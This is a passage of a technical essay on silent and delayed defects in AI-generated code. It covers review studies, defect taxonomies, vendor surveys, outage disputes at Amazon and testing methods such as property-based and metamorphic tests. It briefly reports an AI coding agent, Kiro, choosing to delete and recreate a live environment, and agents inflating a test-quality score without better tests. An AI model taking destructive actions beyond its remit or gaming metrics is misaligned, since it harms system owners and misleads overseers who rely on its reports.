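+    def teleport(self, unit, x, y):
+        """Move a unit straight to (x, y) and stop it there."""
+        if not self.in_bounds(x, y):
+            raise ValueError(f"({x}, {y}) is outside the map")
+        unit.x, unit.y = x, y
+        unit.vx, unit.vy = 0, 0
```

The function has a clear name, an accurate description, a check for bad input and a helpful error message. But it lacks a seventh line, `self.grid.move(unit)`, so the grid still lists the unit in its old cell.

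The unit appears in the right place on the screen because the drawing code uses `x` and `y`. Its own searches also work because they start from its current position. But other units search the cells around themselves and don't find it there, so a teleported archer can shoot at enemies who never shoot back. A short test jump might not reveal the defect because, by the formula for particles on a line, three quarters of the archer's neighbours would still find it after a jump of one cell width. None would after a jump of three cell widths.

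The game loop, in `movement.py`, moves every unit whose speed is not zero and then refreshes its entry in the grid. The error therefore disappears as soon as the archer walks. To object to the change, a reviewer would have to know that:

- the game has a grid of positions, which the six lines never mention;
- the grid stores each unit's cell instead of computing it from `x` and `y` on request;
- the game loop, in another file, normally refreshes the grid;
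- the loop skips units at rest, so it won't correct the archer's entry at the next step;
- combat code finds its targets through the grid, and may do so before the archer moves again.

A reviewer who knows every point except the fourth might deliberately approve the function because they expect the loop to refresh the grid a fraction of a second later. The person who wrote the loop would probably object at once.

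### Defects outside the diff

Omissions are common in agents' failed patches. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in ten Python projects, of which 101 failed the official tests. The agent had changed no code in 16 of those, and 76 of the other 85 were omissions, meaning that a branch, an implementation or a check was missing.

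This category includes more than the missing grid update. In one example, a function was supposed to reject anything other than `True` or `False`, but the agent's check accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. A reviewer who knows Python well could find that mistake without opening another file.

Guo and colleagues also tested AI reviewers. Given only the diff, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accepted all nine omissions in one part of the sample, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27 percent. Both models could confirm an omission once someone had pointed it out. In a separate set of 15 patches from which the researchers had deleted a branch, naming the missing piece raised GPT-4.1's detection rate from 53 to 100 percent and Llama's from 7 to 100. An automatically compiled list of possible problems was much less useful, because GPT-4.1 then caught 91 percent of real defects but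 also rejected 86 percent of acceptable patches.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) presents a benchmark built from bugs that people found and fixed in real projects. Only 46.1 percent of the bugs from open-source projects were visible in the diff that introduced them, compared with 22.8 percent of those from two large company repositories. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. AI reviewers' odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. A reviewer that finds half of the hidden bugs would therefore find about 72 percent of otherwise similar visible ones.

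Even before AI wrote code, human reviewers had much more trouble with defects that required reading code elsewhere, according to studies going back to 2000 cited by Yang and colleagues. Reviews also lead mostly to changes in matters such as structure and documentation. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an older classification in which about 15 percent of the changes that result from review affect what the program does.

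### Why people accept the code

Generated code usually follows conventions, and reviewers may take this as a sign that it is correct. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Those who read more carefully were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) and less often found bugs in code they had accepted (−0.53). These are self-reports, and experience may explain part of the pattern, since about half of the respondents with at least eight years' experience said they read every line, compared with roughly one in eight or fewer of the others.

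Reviewers have good reason to trust neat code from a person, because it often shows that the author took care. A person who writes an input check and a precise error message for `teleport` has probably also looked at how the game moves its units, but a model can write both without having opened `movement.py`.

The evidence that people trust code more because an AI wrote it is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions for labelling data rather than reviewing code. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion marked as AI-generated if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Code review has a similar imbalance of effort, because approving `teleport` takes one click and objecting to it requires reading another file.

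Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 64.9 percent reported that they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If their doubts remained unresolved, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-written one.

Even cautious reviewers may not have time to look for defects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a project in which one developer used an agent to submit as many changes in three days as they had in the previous three years without one. Red Hat, a software company, describes engineers facing 2,000-line diffs in which the agent has also reorganised unrelated files. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted reviews of 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to popular projects. About 61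 percent had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only about 16 percent. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

Splitting work into small changes makes each one easier to read, but `teleport` is already short, at six lines. If one change adds the grid and another adds `teleport`, neither diff contains both.

Reviewers also lack the knowledge that comes from writing the code. A colleague who writes a function has to work out how it fits into the program, but when an agent writes it, the reviewer may be the only person who ever does so. Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, quotes a senior engineer whose agent-written features crashed his company's product twice. He had trouble understanding code he hadn't written, and found it easy to skip the review when everyone was trying to work faster.

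One reader of that post had been more careful and spent several days checking an agent's fix, which then passed a strict review by his colleagues. A week later, he could barely explain the fix to his manager. These are individual accounts, but *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), which covers ordinary reviews as well, reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar also named missing context as a main difficulty of review.

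People often judge a program by watching it run. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a test prompt that asks for a gravity simulation with at least 2,000 particles, sorted into a tree. The grading guidance covers whether the tree works, whether the time-stepping method is stable, whether the requested colours and mouse controls are present, and whether the code is tidy. It doesn't include comparing the computed forces with correct ones. Checking one frame would mean calculating the forces between about two million pairs of particles, which is quick on any modern computer, but the prompt bans the pairwise method that would provide the reference.

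To catch the defect in the game, a viewer would have to notice that something doesn't happen, and enemies who ignore an archer just look like they have poor tactics.

### Experiments with human reviewers

Khojah and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled code longer, by up to 60 percent for more complex passages. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same.

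The study did not measure how many faults the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Each file was also self-contained, which made the experiment easier to control but excluded defects like the one in `teleport`.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label credited a person or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Rahman and colleagues also describe a laboratory study of 28 students, in which those who knew that a language model had written the code checked it more and repaired it better. These studies suggest that unfamiliar or complicated code is a bigger problem than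 misplaced trust in AI.

An automatic review can also influence the person who reads it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatic review. Yang and colleagues report that developers who had one found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. The automatic review had drawn their attention to particular places. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

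No experiment appears to have measured how often people notice defects like the one in `teleport`, where generated code fails to update derived state.

### How well AI reviewers do

AI reviewers have been measured more directly. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models the same 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the original benchmark tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly according to the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS*. The reviewers had the whole repository and could run commands and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering:

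| Model | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even the best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches, although it rarely rejected a correct one. If 600 patches passed a project's tests and 100 of them were wrong, it would accept about 471 of the 500 correct patches and 45 of the wrong ones. The share of correct patches would rise from 83 percent before review to 91 percent among accepted patches, a cheap improvement at about 12 cents a review.

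The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. The report clearly required it in only six cases, and the reviewers accepted a smaller share of those six at every setting.

Opus 5.5 could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from memory. When such a memory seemed to decide its review, it accepted 71 percent of the wrong patches, compared with 46 percent in its other reviews. That gap could also be due to harder patches. Either way, the results may not apply to a private project whose fixes no model has seen.

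Yang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers would find a known bug without being told there was one. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9 percent of tasks, while Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7 percent. Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff.

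These are detection rates only. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and the benchmark doesn't establish how many of the others were false alarms.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code review systems on 174 known defects, and the best systems found only about a third. Those systems used older models, such as GPT-5.2, but the benchmark had already excluded defects that a reviewer could not infer from the code change. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent of the defects, even though AI judges rated 78 percent of its comments as useful. A team that judged this tool by the quality of its comments would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

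### Whether the whole repository helps

An AI reviewer can't discover the game's grid without access to `movement.py` or another file that uses the grid. When Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug, it had access to the other relevant repositories.

Giving a model more code doesn't always improve its review. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested models on 350 proposed changes, both with the diff alone and with surrounding code added. Adding unstructured file contents made the models worse at finding issues that depended on context. *AACR-Bench* (2026) also attributes some wrong comments to irrelevant code retrieved automatically from the repository.

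In the runs that Yang and colleagues analysed, agents could search for themselves, but most failures came after they had opened the right file. The agents opened the file containing the defect 95.6 percent of the time, commented on it 80.2 percent of the time and correctly identified the bug 56.2 percent of the time.

Some agents relied on the author's description of the change. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description both stated what it was supposed to do. An agent that reads "Move a unit straight to (x, y)" above `teleport` could make the same mistake. Running code also made up only 8 percent of the agents' steps.

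A repository also doesn't help if it doesn't contain the rule that the code breaks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted errors that broke only the conventions of a particular field, such as interpolating interest rates linearly when the convention was logarithmic. Detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the error. In all five reviews of the interest-rate function, the AI reviewer raised a different concern, about sorting, and declared the method correct. The rule that `teleport` breaks is easier to find, because the game loop follows that rule every time it moves a unit.

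### Defects that reviewers caught

Reviewers do catch real bugs before a change is merged. Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 human review discussions and confirmed 865 bugs that the code authors then fixed, about one for every ten discussions. They also report that people catch 50 percent of the bugs in their benchmark, but only because they built it from 500 bugs found before merging and 500 found afterwards. The benchmark doesn't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

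People and agents each catch some problems that the other misses. Together, the bugs that people had caught and those that Opus 5 found would cover 82.1 percent of the benchmark. People were better at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents were better at finding severe bugs.

Maintainers do reject some agent-written code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8 percent of agent-written changes, compared with 91.0 percent of human-written ones. The maintainers in METR's study also rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

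AI reviewers sometimes catch omissions too. While reviewing a change to GitExtensions, a Windows program for managing code, Opus 5 installed the development tools, tested the build, and proved that the finished program was missing a required library file. Other models had overlooked this defect.

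## How common these defects are, and how human-written code compares

Silent failures are especially hard to count because a defect cannot be counted until it is found. Large studies therefore tend to count errors that automated tools can detect.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analysed 86,726 faulty programs that seven language models wrote for programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 failed while running. The researchers left out programs that ran but printed a wrong answer, because classifying those requires working out what each program was supposed to do. Contest programs also stop after printing their answer, so they rarely run long enough for a delayed failure to appear.

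The same mistake may or may not count as a silent failure, depending on the language. A Java program that reads past the end of an array raises an exception, but a C program may read whatever comes next in memory and carry on with that value.

Newer models make far fewer visible errors. On the same C++ problems, Nogueira and colleagues counted 2,486 compilation errors for Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, and 102 for the larger and more recent gpt-oss-120b. But a drop in visible errors doesn't imply a similar drop in silent ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 programs, an old model writes 200 that crash and 50 that are silently wrong, while a new model writes 10 that crash and 50 that are silently wrong. Crashes fall by 95 percent, but the silent share of all faulty programs rises from 20 to 83 percent.

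Comparisons between AI-written and human-written code can also mislead because people may look harder for defects in one than in the other. Suppose both have 20 silent defects per 1,000 changes, and reviewers find a quarter of those in the human-written code, or five. If they distrust AI and find half of the defects in its code, they report ten, and AI looks twice as bad. If they barely read the AI-written changes and find a tenth of the defects, they report two, and AI looks better. Both situations are realistic, since many developers say they distrust AI-written changes and many agent-written changes have no recorded review.

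Researchers can measure silent failures directly when they have an oracle, but the rates depend heavily on the task. Reported rates range from an estimated 11 percent of passing patches in one study of SWE-bench Verified to 68 percent of one model's runnable inputs in MooseBench. Averaging these figures would not give a rate for AI-generated code in general.

### Defects that developers blamed on AI

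In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected defects that developers had noticed and attributed to AI. They searched public commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", and confirmed 230 of the 914 matches. Most of the others were false matches, such as fixes for bugs that an AI tool had reported.

The researchers also read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model seemed to apologise for a mistake, and found 453 exchanges about real errors in its code. Finally, they interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers. They sorted everything into 87 types of issue, which include matters such as style and documentation. The first seven types in this table can easily be silent or delayed, while the last two are usually easier to notice:

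| Type of issue | Commits | Conversation exchanges | Interview passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing handling of unusual cases | 13 | 25 | 6 |
| Inadequate error handling or checks | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong condition | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Invalid fixed value or placeholder | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Arithmetic error | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong synchronisation of parallel work | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Resources not released | 1 | 0 | 1 |
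| Unsuitable algorithm | 7 | 54 | 10 |
| Call to a function that doesn't exist | 15 | 47 | 6 |

Developers mostly caught unsuitable algorithms during the conversation. Tufano and colleagues suggest that people rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. Poor error handling and arithmetic errors show the opposite pattern, which suggests that they more often got past the person who accepted the code. But the numbers are small, and the conversations could reveal only defects that somebody had noticed.

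Not every case in the first seven rows was silent. In one commit, a developer replaced an invalid checksum that Copilot had written for a software download. The wrong value would have made the script reject the download, which is hard to overlook. A better example of a silent failure comes from a polling application, where Copilot's code sorted the answer options alphabetically "for no reason". The poll would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know the intended order.

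Invalid fixed values and placeholders do not appear in the five earlier taxonomies that the researchers compared with their own. Those taxonomies came from benchmark problems, which normally supply all the information a program needs. In real projects, a value may be missing, as the access key was in DAPLab's journal app.

The taxonomy has no type for stale derived state, and only two reports concern resources that a program failed to release. This is weak evidence that such defects are rare, because whoever fixes a leak weeks later may not know that an AI model wrote the code, or may not mention it in the commit message. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses such fixes. They also don't know how much AI-generated code the projects contain, so they can't convert their counts into defect rates.

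In the interviews, 19 of the 20 participants described AI-generated code that was valid but had bugs that were hard to spot by reading it. Eight thought many of the faults resembled those of human developers, and three compared them to junior developers' mistakes.

### The same changes made by people and models

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same work. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 small changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects. For each change, the models received the file as it was beforehand and a description of the change, and had one attempt. The models were GPT-4o, whose training data ends in 2024, and two small ones that run on a laptop, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Ministral3 14B. Unlike current coding agents, they could not run the code or correct it after seeing an error.

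A program that scans code for likely mistakes reported 61 problems in the human versions and 159 in GPT-4o's. Of GPT-4o's problems, 71 were undeclared names and syntax or similar errors, which generally stop a program from compiling. The gap between the other 88 and the human total comes from unsafe conversions between data types, which can silently corrupt data. GPT-4o's code had 64 of them and the human code had 34. The human code had slightly more possible uses of a null pointer, 23 against 18. Qwen3-Coder's code had only 53 problems, but 44 of its patches were empty or incomplete.

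The projects' tests missed many wrong patches. Chong and colleagues could run the tests on 143 of GPT-4o's patches, and 124 passed. Two doctoral students also inspected every patch. For FFmpeg, a program that processes audio and video, all 56 tested patches passed, but the students judged only ten of GPT-4o's 75 patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 must have been wrong. The same calculation for each project gives a total of at least 69 wrong patches among the 124 that passed, or 56 percent.

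The 56 percent figure is far above the 20 percent that stronger tests rejected in the largest SWE-bench sample, partly because many of the original changes came without a test for the bug they fixed, so even a patch that changes nothing can pass. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged for eight of the FFmpeg tasks. The figure reflects weak tests as much as an old model, so it is not a valid estimate for current agents.

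The study controls for the task, the surrounding code and the tests, but it compares the models' first attempts with human work that the projects had already accepted. The programmers could compile, test and revise their code before submitting it. Their patches were also the reference for judging the models, so defects in the patches themselves would be hard to detect by inspection.

In one case, the human version did not follow its own description. A function in jansson, a library for handling data files, was supposed to return 0 if its input was of the wrong type. The human version returned −1, while all three models wrote 0 as described. (All three versions then failed to compile because they used names that didn't exist.)

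A balanced comparison would use either first drafts or accepted changes for both human-written and AI-generated code, and follow both for the same length of time. The soak tests of generated services came closer to this, and in them memory use grew faster in the three hand-written programs than in their generated counterparts.

### Surveys of engineers and managers

Several companies that sell tools for reviewing, debugging or monitoring software paid for surveys about AI-generated code in 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one for Undo, which the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted (*Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, InfoQ, 2026). *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers a LeadDev survey that CodeRabbit sponsored.

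Three more sources date from earlier in the year or give no month: Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026), New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) and a Lightrun survey that Knowles (2026) describes in *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds*.

| Paid for by | What the company sells | Who answered | One of the main results |
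|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months |
| CodeRabbit | AI code review | 377 engineers and leaders in the US and Europe | 26% are very confident they understand AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones |
| Qodo | AI code review | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% had at least one AI-related incident |
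| New Relic | Monitoring tools | Technology leaders | 78% report more incidents after AI-generated code ships |
| Lightrun | Tools for debugging live software | 200 reliability and operations leaders in the US, UK and EU | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |

These are opinions, mostly from managers, and each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey describes. Lightrun's 43 percent comes from a poll, not from measuring code. According to SecurityBrief UK, the code had passed tests before release, so if the estimate is roughly right, delayed discovery is very common. Undo's respondents likewise estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Stokel-Walker gives no figure from before the engineers had AI tools.

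A large share of companies can have at least one incident even if the defect rate is very low. If one AI-assisted change in 1,000 causes an incident, a company that makes 1,660 such changes in six months has an 81 percent chance of at least one, since 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁶⁰ ≈ 0.81. Large companies may make many more changes. If the survey had asked about incidents linked to human-written code, most respondents would presumably have said yes as well.

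New Relic's question about whether incidents have increased is more informative, but any increase may reflect a larger amount of code. In LeadDev's survey, half the respondents said that proposed changes per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI tools. A company that made 25 percent more changes, with the same risk per change, would expect 25 percent more incidents. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports studies in which developers release more software with AI and spend more time fixing it afterwards.

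New Relic's respondents mostly rated AI-generated code above human-written code at review but reported more incidents later. This fits the evidence that tidy code can mislead reviewers, but the support is weak because the same people gave both answers from memory, and the incidents managers remember are usually ones that users noticed.

### The disputed outages at Amazon

People can disagree about whether AI caused even a single incident. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March. One kept shoppers from checkout, account information and prices for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that reference before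 staff met to discuss the outages.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, an article in Canadian Occupational Safety, reports that the company tightened its procedures more generally.

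If Amazon's account is right, the original fault was stale documentation, which the AI tool passed on as current advice. One manager might call this an AI-related incident and another might blame the wiki or the engineer, so the survey figures depend partly on how respondents classify such cases.

An outage in December 2025 led to a similar dispute. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers at Amazon's cloud division let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. The outage affected one cloud cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

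The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check this, the company would have to compare incidents per change with and without AI, for changes of similar size and risk. Even then, the comparison would mostly cover visible failures, because incident records include a six-hour outage but may miss a page that shows slightly wrong prices.

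## Checks that expose delayed failures

A team has to look for silent failures deliberately, and there are several general methods for doing so. A simpler design can also prevent some of these failures.

### Keeping one copy of each fact

The surest way to stop derived state from going stale is not to store it. The bookshop could compute its total value whenever someone asks for it:

```python
@property
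def value(self):
    return sum(price for title, price in self.books.values())
```

`import_list` can't leave this total out of date, because there is no stored total to update. The drawback is that the program has to add up the books every time it uses the total. Adding up 540 books takes well under a millisecond, but adding up 50 million would take Python several seconds, which is too long for a web page.

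If the program needs a stored copy for speed, every change should go through one shared function, as `import_list` should have gone through `add`. Python does not enforce this, so a function written later can still change `self.books` directly. Searching the code for such lines takes seconds, and a project can run the search along with its tests, but the search won't find a separate script that writes straight to the database.

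Code that exists in only one place can still be wrong. If the only function that adds up prices leaves out a discount, every page shows the same wrong total, and there is no second total to compare it with.

In *AI code quality*, Hall (2026) advises reviewers to check whether a change repeats a rule already in the program. This is one developer's advice, and no experiment appears to have measured how much keeping each rule in one place reduces failures in generated code.

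### Random sequences of operations

*Property-based testing* checks a general rule on many random inputs, instead of comparing a few outputs with expected values. In its stateful form, each input is a sequence of operations, so the test builds up a history that is missing when a test starts from a clean state.

Here is an inventory with a cached total:

```python
class Inventory:
    def __init__(self):
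        self.stock = {}                  # item -> units
        self.total = 0                   # cached sum of all units

    def receive(self, item, n):
        self.stock[item] = self.stock.get(item, 0) + n
        self.total += n

    def remove(self, item):              # item discontinued
        self.stock.pop(item, None)       # total stays as it was
```

The test below uses Hypothesis, Python's standard library for this method:

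```python
items = sampled_from(["tea", "rice"])

class InventoryTest(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.inv = Inventory()
        self.model = []                  # one entry per unit

    @rule(item=items, n=integers(1, 9))
    def receive(self, item, n):
        self.inv.receive(item, n)
        self.model += [item] * n

    @rule(item=items)
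    def remove(self, item):
        self.inv.remove(item)
        self.model = [x for x in self.model if x != item]

    @invariant()
    def total_agrees(self):
        assert self.inv.total == len(self.model)
```

The list `self.model` is a second version of the inventory, too simple to go stale. Hypothesis picks operations at random, applies each one to both versions and then compares the totals. One run might go like this:

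| Operation | Cached total | Units in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Receive 7 tea | 7 | 7 |
| Remove rice | 7 | 7 |
| Receive 3 rice | 10 | 10 |
| Receive 2 tea | 12 | 12 |
| Remove tea | 12 | 3 |

The last comparison fails. Hypothesis then *shrinks* the sequence by leaving out operations and lowering numbers, and keeps each change if the test still fails. The rice turns out not to matter, and neither does the second delivery of tea. Two operations remain:

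```python
receive("tea", 1)
remove("tea")
```

The cached total is 1, but the model is empty. Neither operation causes a failure by itself, so a test that runs each one separately on a new inventory passes.

How quickly the test finds the fault depends on how many item names it draws from. If both operations are equally likely, 97 percent of ten-operation sequences with two names expose the fault. With 1,000 names, the figure falls to about 1.1 percent because a random removal rarely hits an item the shop has received. A run of a hundred such sequences would miss the fault about a third of the time.

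The runs take seconds, so most of the work is writing the model and the rules. The test tries only the operations that have rules, so it misses a new write path unless someone adds a rule for it. Finding a slow leak still takes a soak test. The test can also catch faults that depend on the date if moving the clock is one of the operations, because a random sequence can then include a jump to 29 February.

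### Agents that write the properties

Few programmers use property-based tests, largely because good properties are hard to think of, but AI agents can now propose them. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do it. It plants 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' own tests miss all of these bugs, and the agents have to work out the correct behavior from the documentation alone.

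On average, eight models found 66 percent of the bugs that depend on a single condition and 60 percent of those that need several conditions at once. They found 51 percent of the bugs that appear only across several calls or runs, as in the inventory.

Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers added later, found 39 percent of all the bugs when they asked it only to write a failing test, and 81 percent when they told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation. It was evidently able to write such tests, but without the instruction it usually stopped after one bug. The instruction didn't help every model, and Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 50 to 42 percent.

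In a sample of bugs that agents missed despite writing property tests, 31 percent went undetected because the agent had configured Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered them. Another 31 percent went undetected because the tests drew random values from the wrong range, as with the 1,000 item names above.

Planted bugs show what agents miss, and researchers have also run agents on real software to see what they can find. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent read Python packages, wrote properties, ran the tests and reported any failures it judged genuine. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same agent for larger programs, such as databases and compilers. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a campaign in which agents also kept improving the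 random inputs.

| Study | Software | Bugs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | 100 Python packages | 984 reports; 56% of a sample of 50 were valid | About $10 per valid bug |
| Naziri and colleagues | Ten large programs | 180 reports; maintainers have confirmed 65 new bugs | About $2.20 per feature tested |
| Keles | Five Rust and C++ programs | 80 verified bugs | About $4 per bug |

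Many of these bugs were silent. One function that Maaz and colleagues tested was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks but kept returning the first chunk. Checking that the chunks added up to the original exposed the bug. The agent that Naziri and colleagues used wrote a 92-line model of the rules of cronie, a job scheduler for Unix, and found that cronie's tool for previewing run times wrongly listed a Monday run for a job set to run every second day of the week, starting on Sunday.

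False alarms are the main drawback missing from the table. Only nine of the 30 unfiltered test failures that Naziri and colleagues sampled were real bugs. Keles also found that agents could raise the score meant to measure the quality of their random inputs without making the tests any better at finding bugs.

These campaigns tested mostly established open-source projects, so they don't show how many bugs the method would find in newly generated code. The best figure for that comes from an experiment by He and colleagues. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this experiment, feeding property failures back to the model that wrote the code raised its success rate by 23 to 37 percent over ordinary test-driven development. These are relative gains, so a rate of 50 percent would rise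 to between 62 and 69 percent.

Tanaka and colleagues used 16 faulty sample solutions from HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. Model-written property tests and model-written example tests each exposed 11 of them. Together they exposed 13, which is a reason to use both.

### Properties that repeat the misreading

A model can misread a program's purpose when it writes a property, just as it can when it writes an ordinary test. Maaz and colleagues describe a false alarm about `LookupDict`, a class in a Python networking library. The agent reported that the class didn't behave like a dictionary, as its name and structure suggest it should, but the maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it was never meant to.

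The opposite mistake is worse because it goes unnoticed. An AI model that reads the inventory code before writing the test might treat `total` as the count of all units ever received. If it writes `self.model` the same way, the code and `self.model` agree and the test passes.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write formal specifications for faulty programs, and some of the specifications accepted the faulty code. In most of these cases, the specification repeated the code's mistake rather than requiring too little.

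Taking properties from the documentation instead of the code reduces this risk. The documentation stated the property for 78 percent of the tests that Naziri and colleagues analysed. A person can also check a property such as "the total equals the number of units in stock" without reading the program, which is much easier than judging a 2,000-line diff.

### Comparing two runs

Sometimes testers can't write even a simple model because no one knows the correct answer. They can then use *metamorphic testing*, which checks a relation that must hold between runs. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs it again and compares the results. If the relation fails, at least one run is wrong. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to 1998 and lists Meta, NASA and Google among its users.

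A useful relation for delayed failures is that restarting the program shouldn't change its results. Suppose a French customer orders a book from the shop with the cached delivery fee, the shop raises the fee from €5 to €7, and the customer orders again. Without a restart, the program charges €5 both times. With a restart just before the second order, it charges €5 and then €7. The tester can tell from this difference that there is a fault, even without knowing the correct fee.

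The same check works for the simulation with the stale grid. After 100 steps, the tester copies the positions into a new instance of the program, which builds its own grid. The old instance finds about 750 of the 1,000 neighbour pairs and the new one finds them all.

The test takes up to twice as long as a single run, and the program must be able to save and reload its data. The test misses any error that the program saves with that data. If the inventory stores its cached total in the database, the wrong total survives the restart and both runs give the same result.

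A relation can also be false. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a relation for YAML, a configuration file format, under which adding spaces at the end of a file should make no difference. In certain text blocks, the spaces become part of the content, so the test reported errors in a correct program. ChatGPT's repair removed the false alarms that resembled the examples it had seen, but others remained.

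In some fields, mathematics guarantees the relations. For example, if a program looks for the cheapest delivery plan under a set of limits, loosening a limit can never make the best plan more expensive. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) uses such provable relations to check optimisation code written by models. In other fields, people or models have to guess the relations. Asking several models doesn't fully solve this, because their training data overlap and they may have the same blind spots. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method.

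### Deleting lines on purpose

*Mutation testing* checks how well a test suite detects faults. A tool introduces a small fault into the program, creating a mutant, and runs the suite. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the suite would also miss that fault if it occurred by accident.

We can check how well tests protect against stale data by deleting one refresh line at a time and rerunning them. The bookshop has seven refreshes, three each in `add` and `sell` and one in `import_list`. The earlier test of `import_list` fails if we delete the line that updates the count. If that is the shop's only test, the other six deletions go undetected because it never runs `add` or `sell`.

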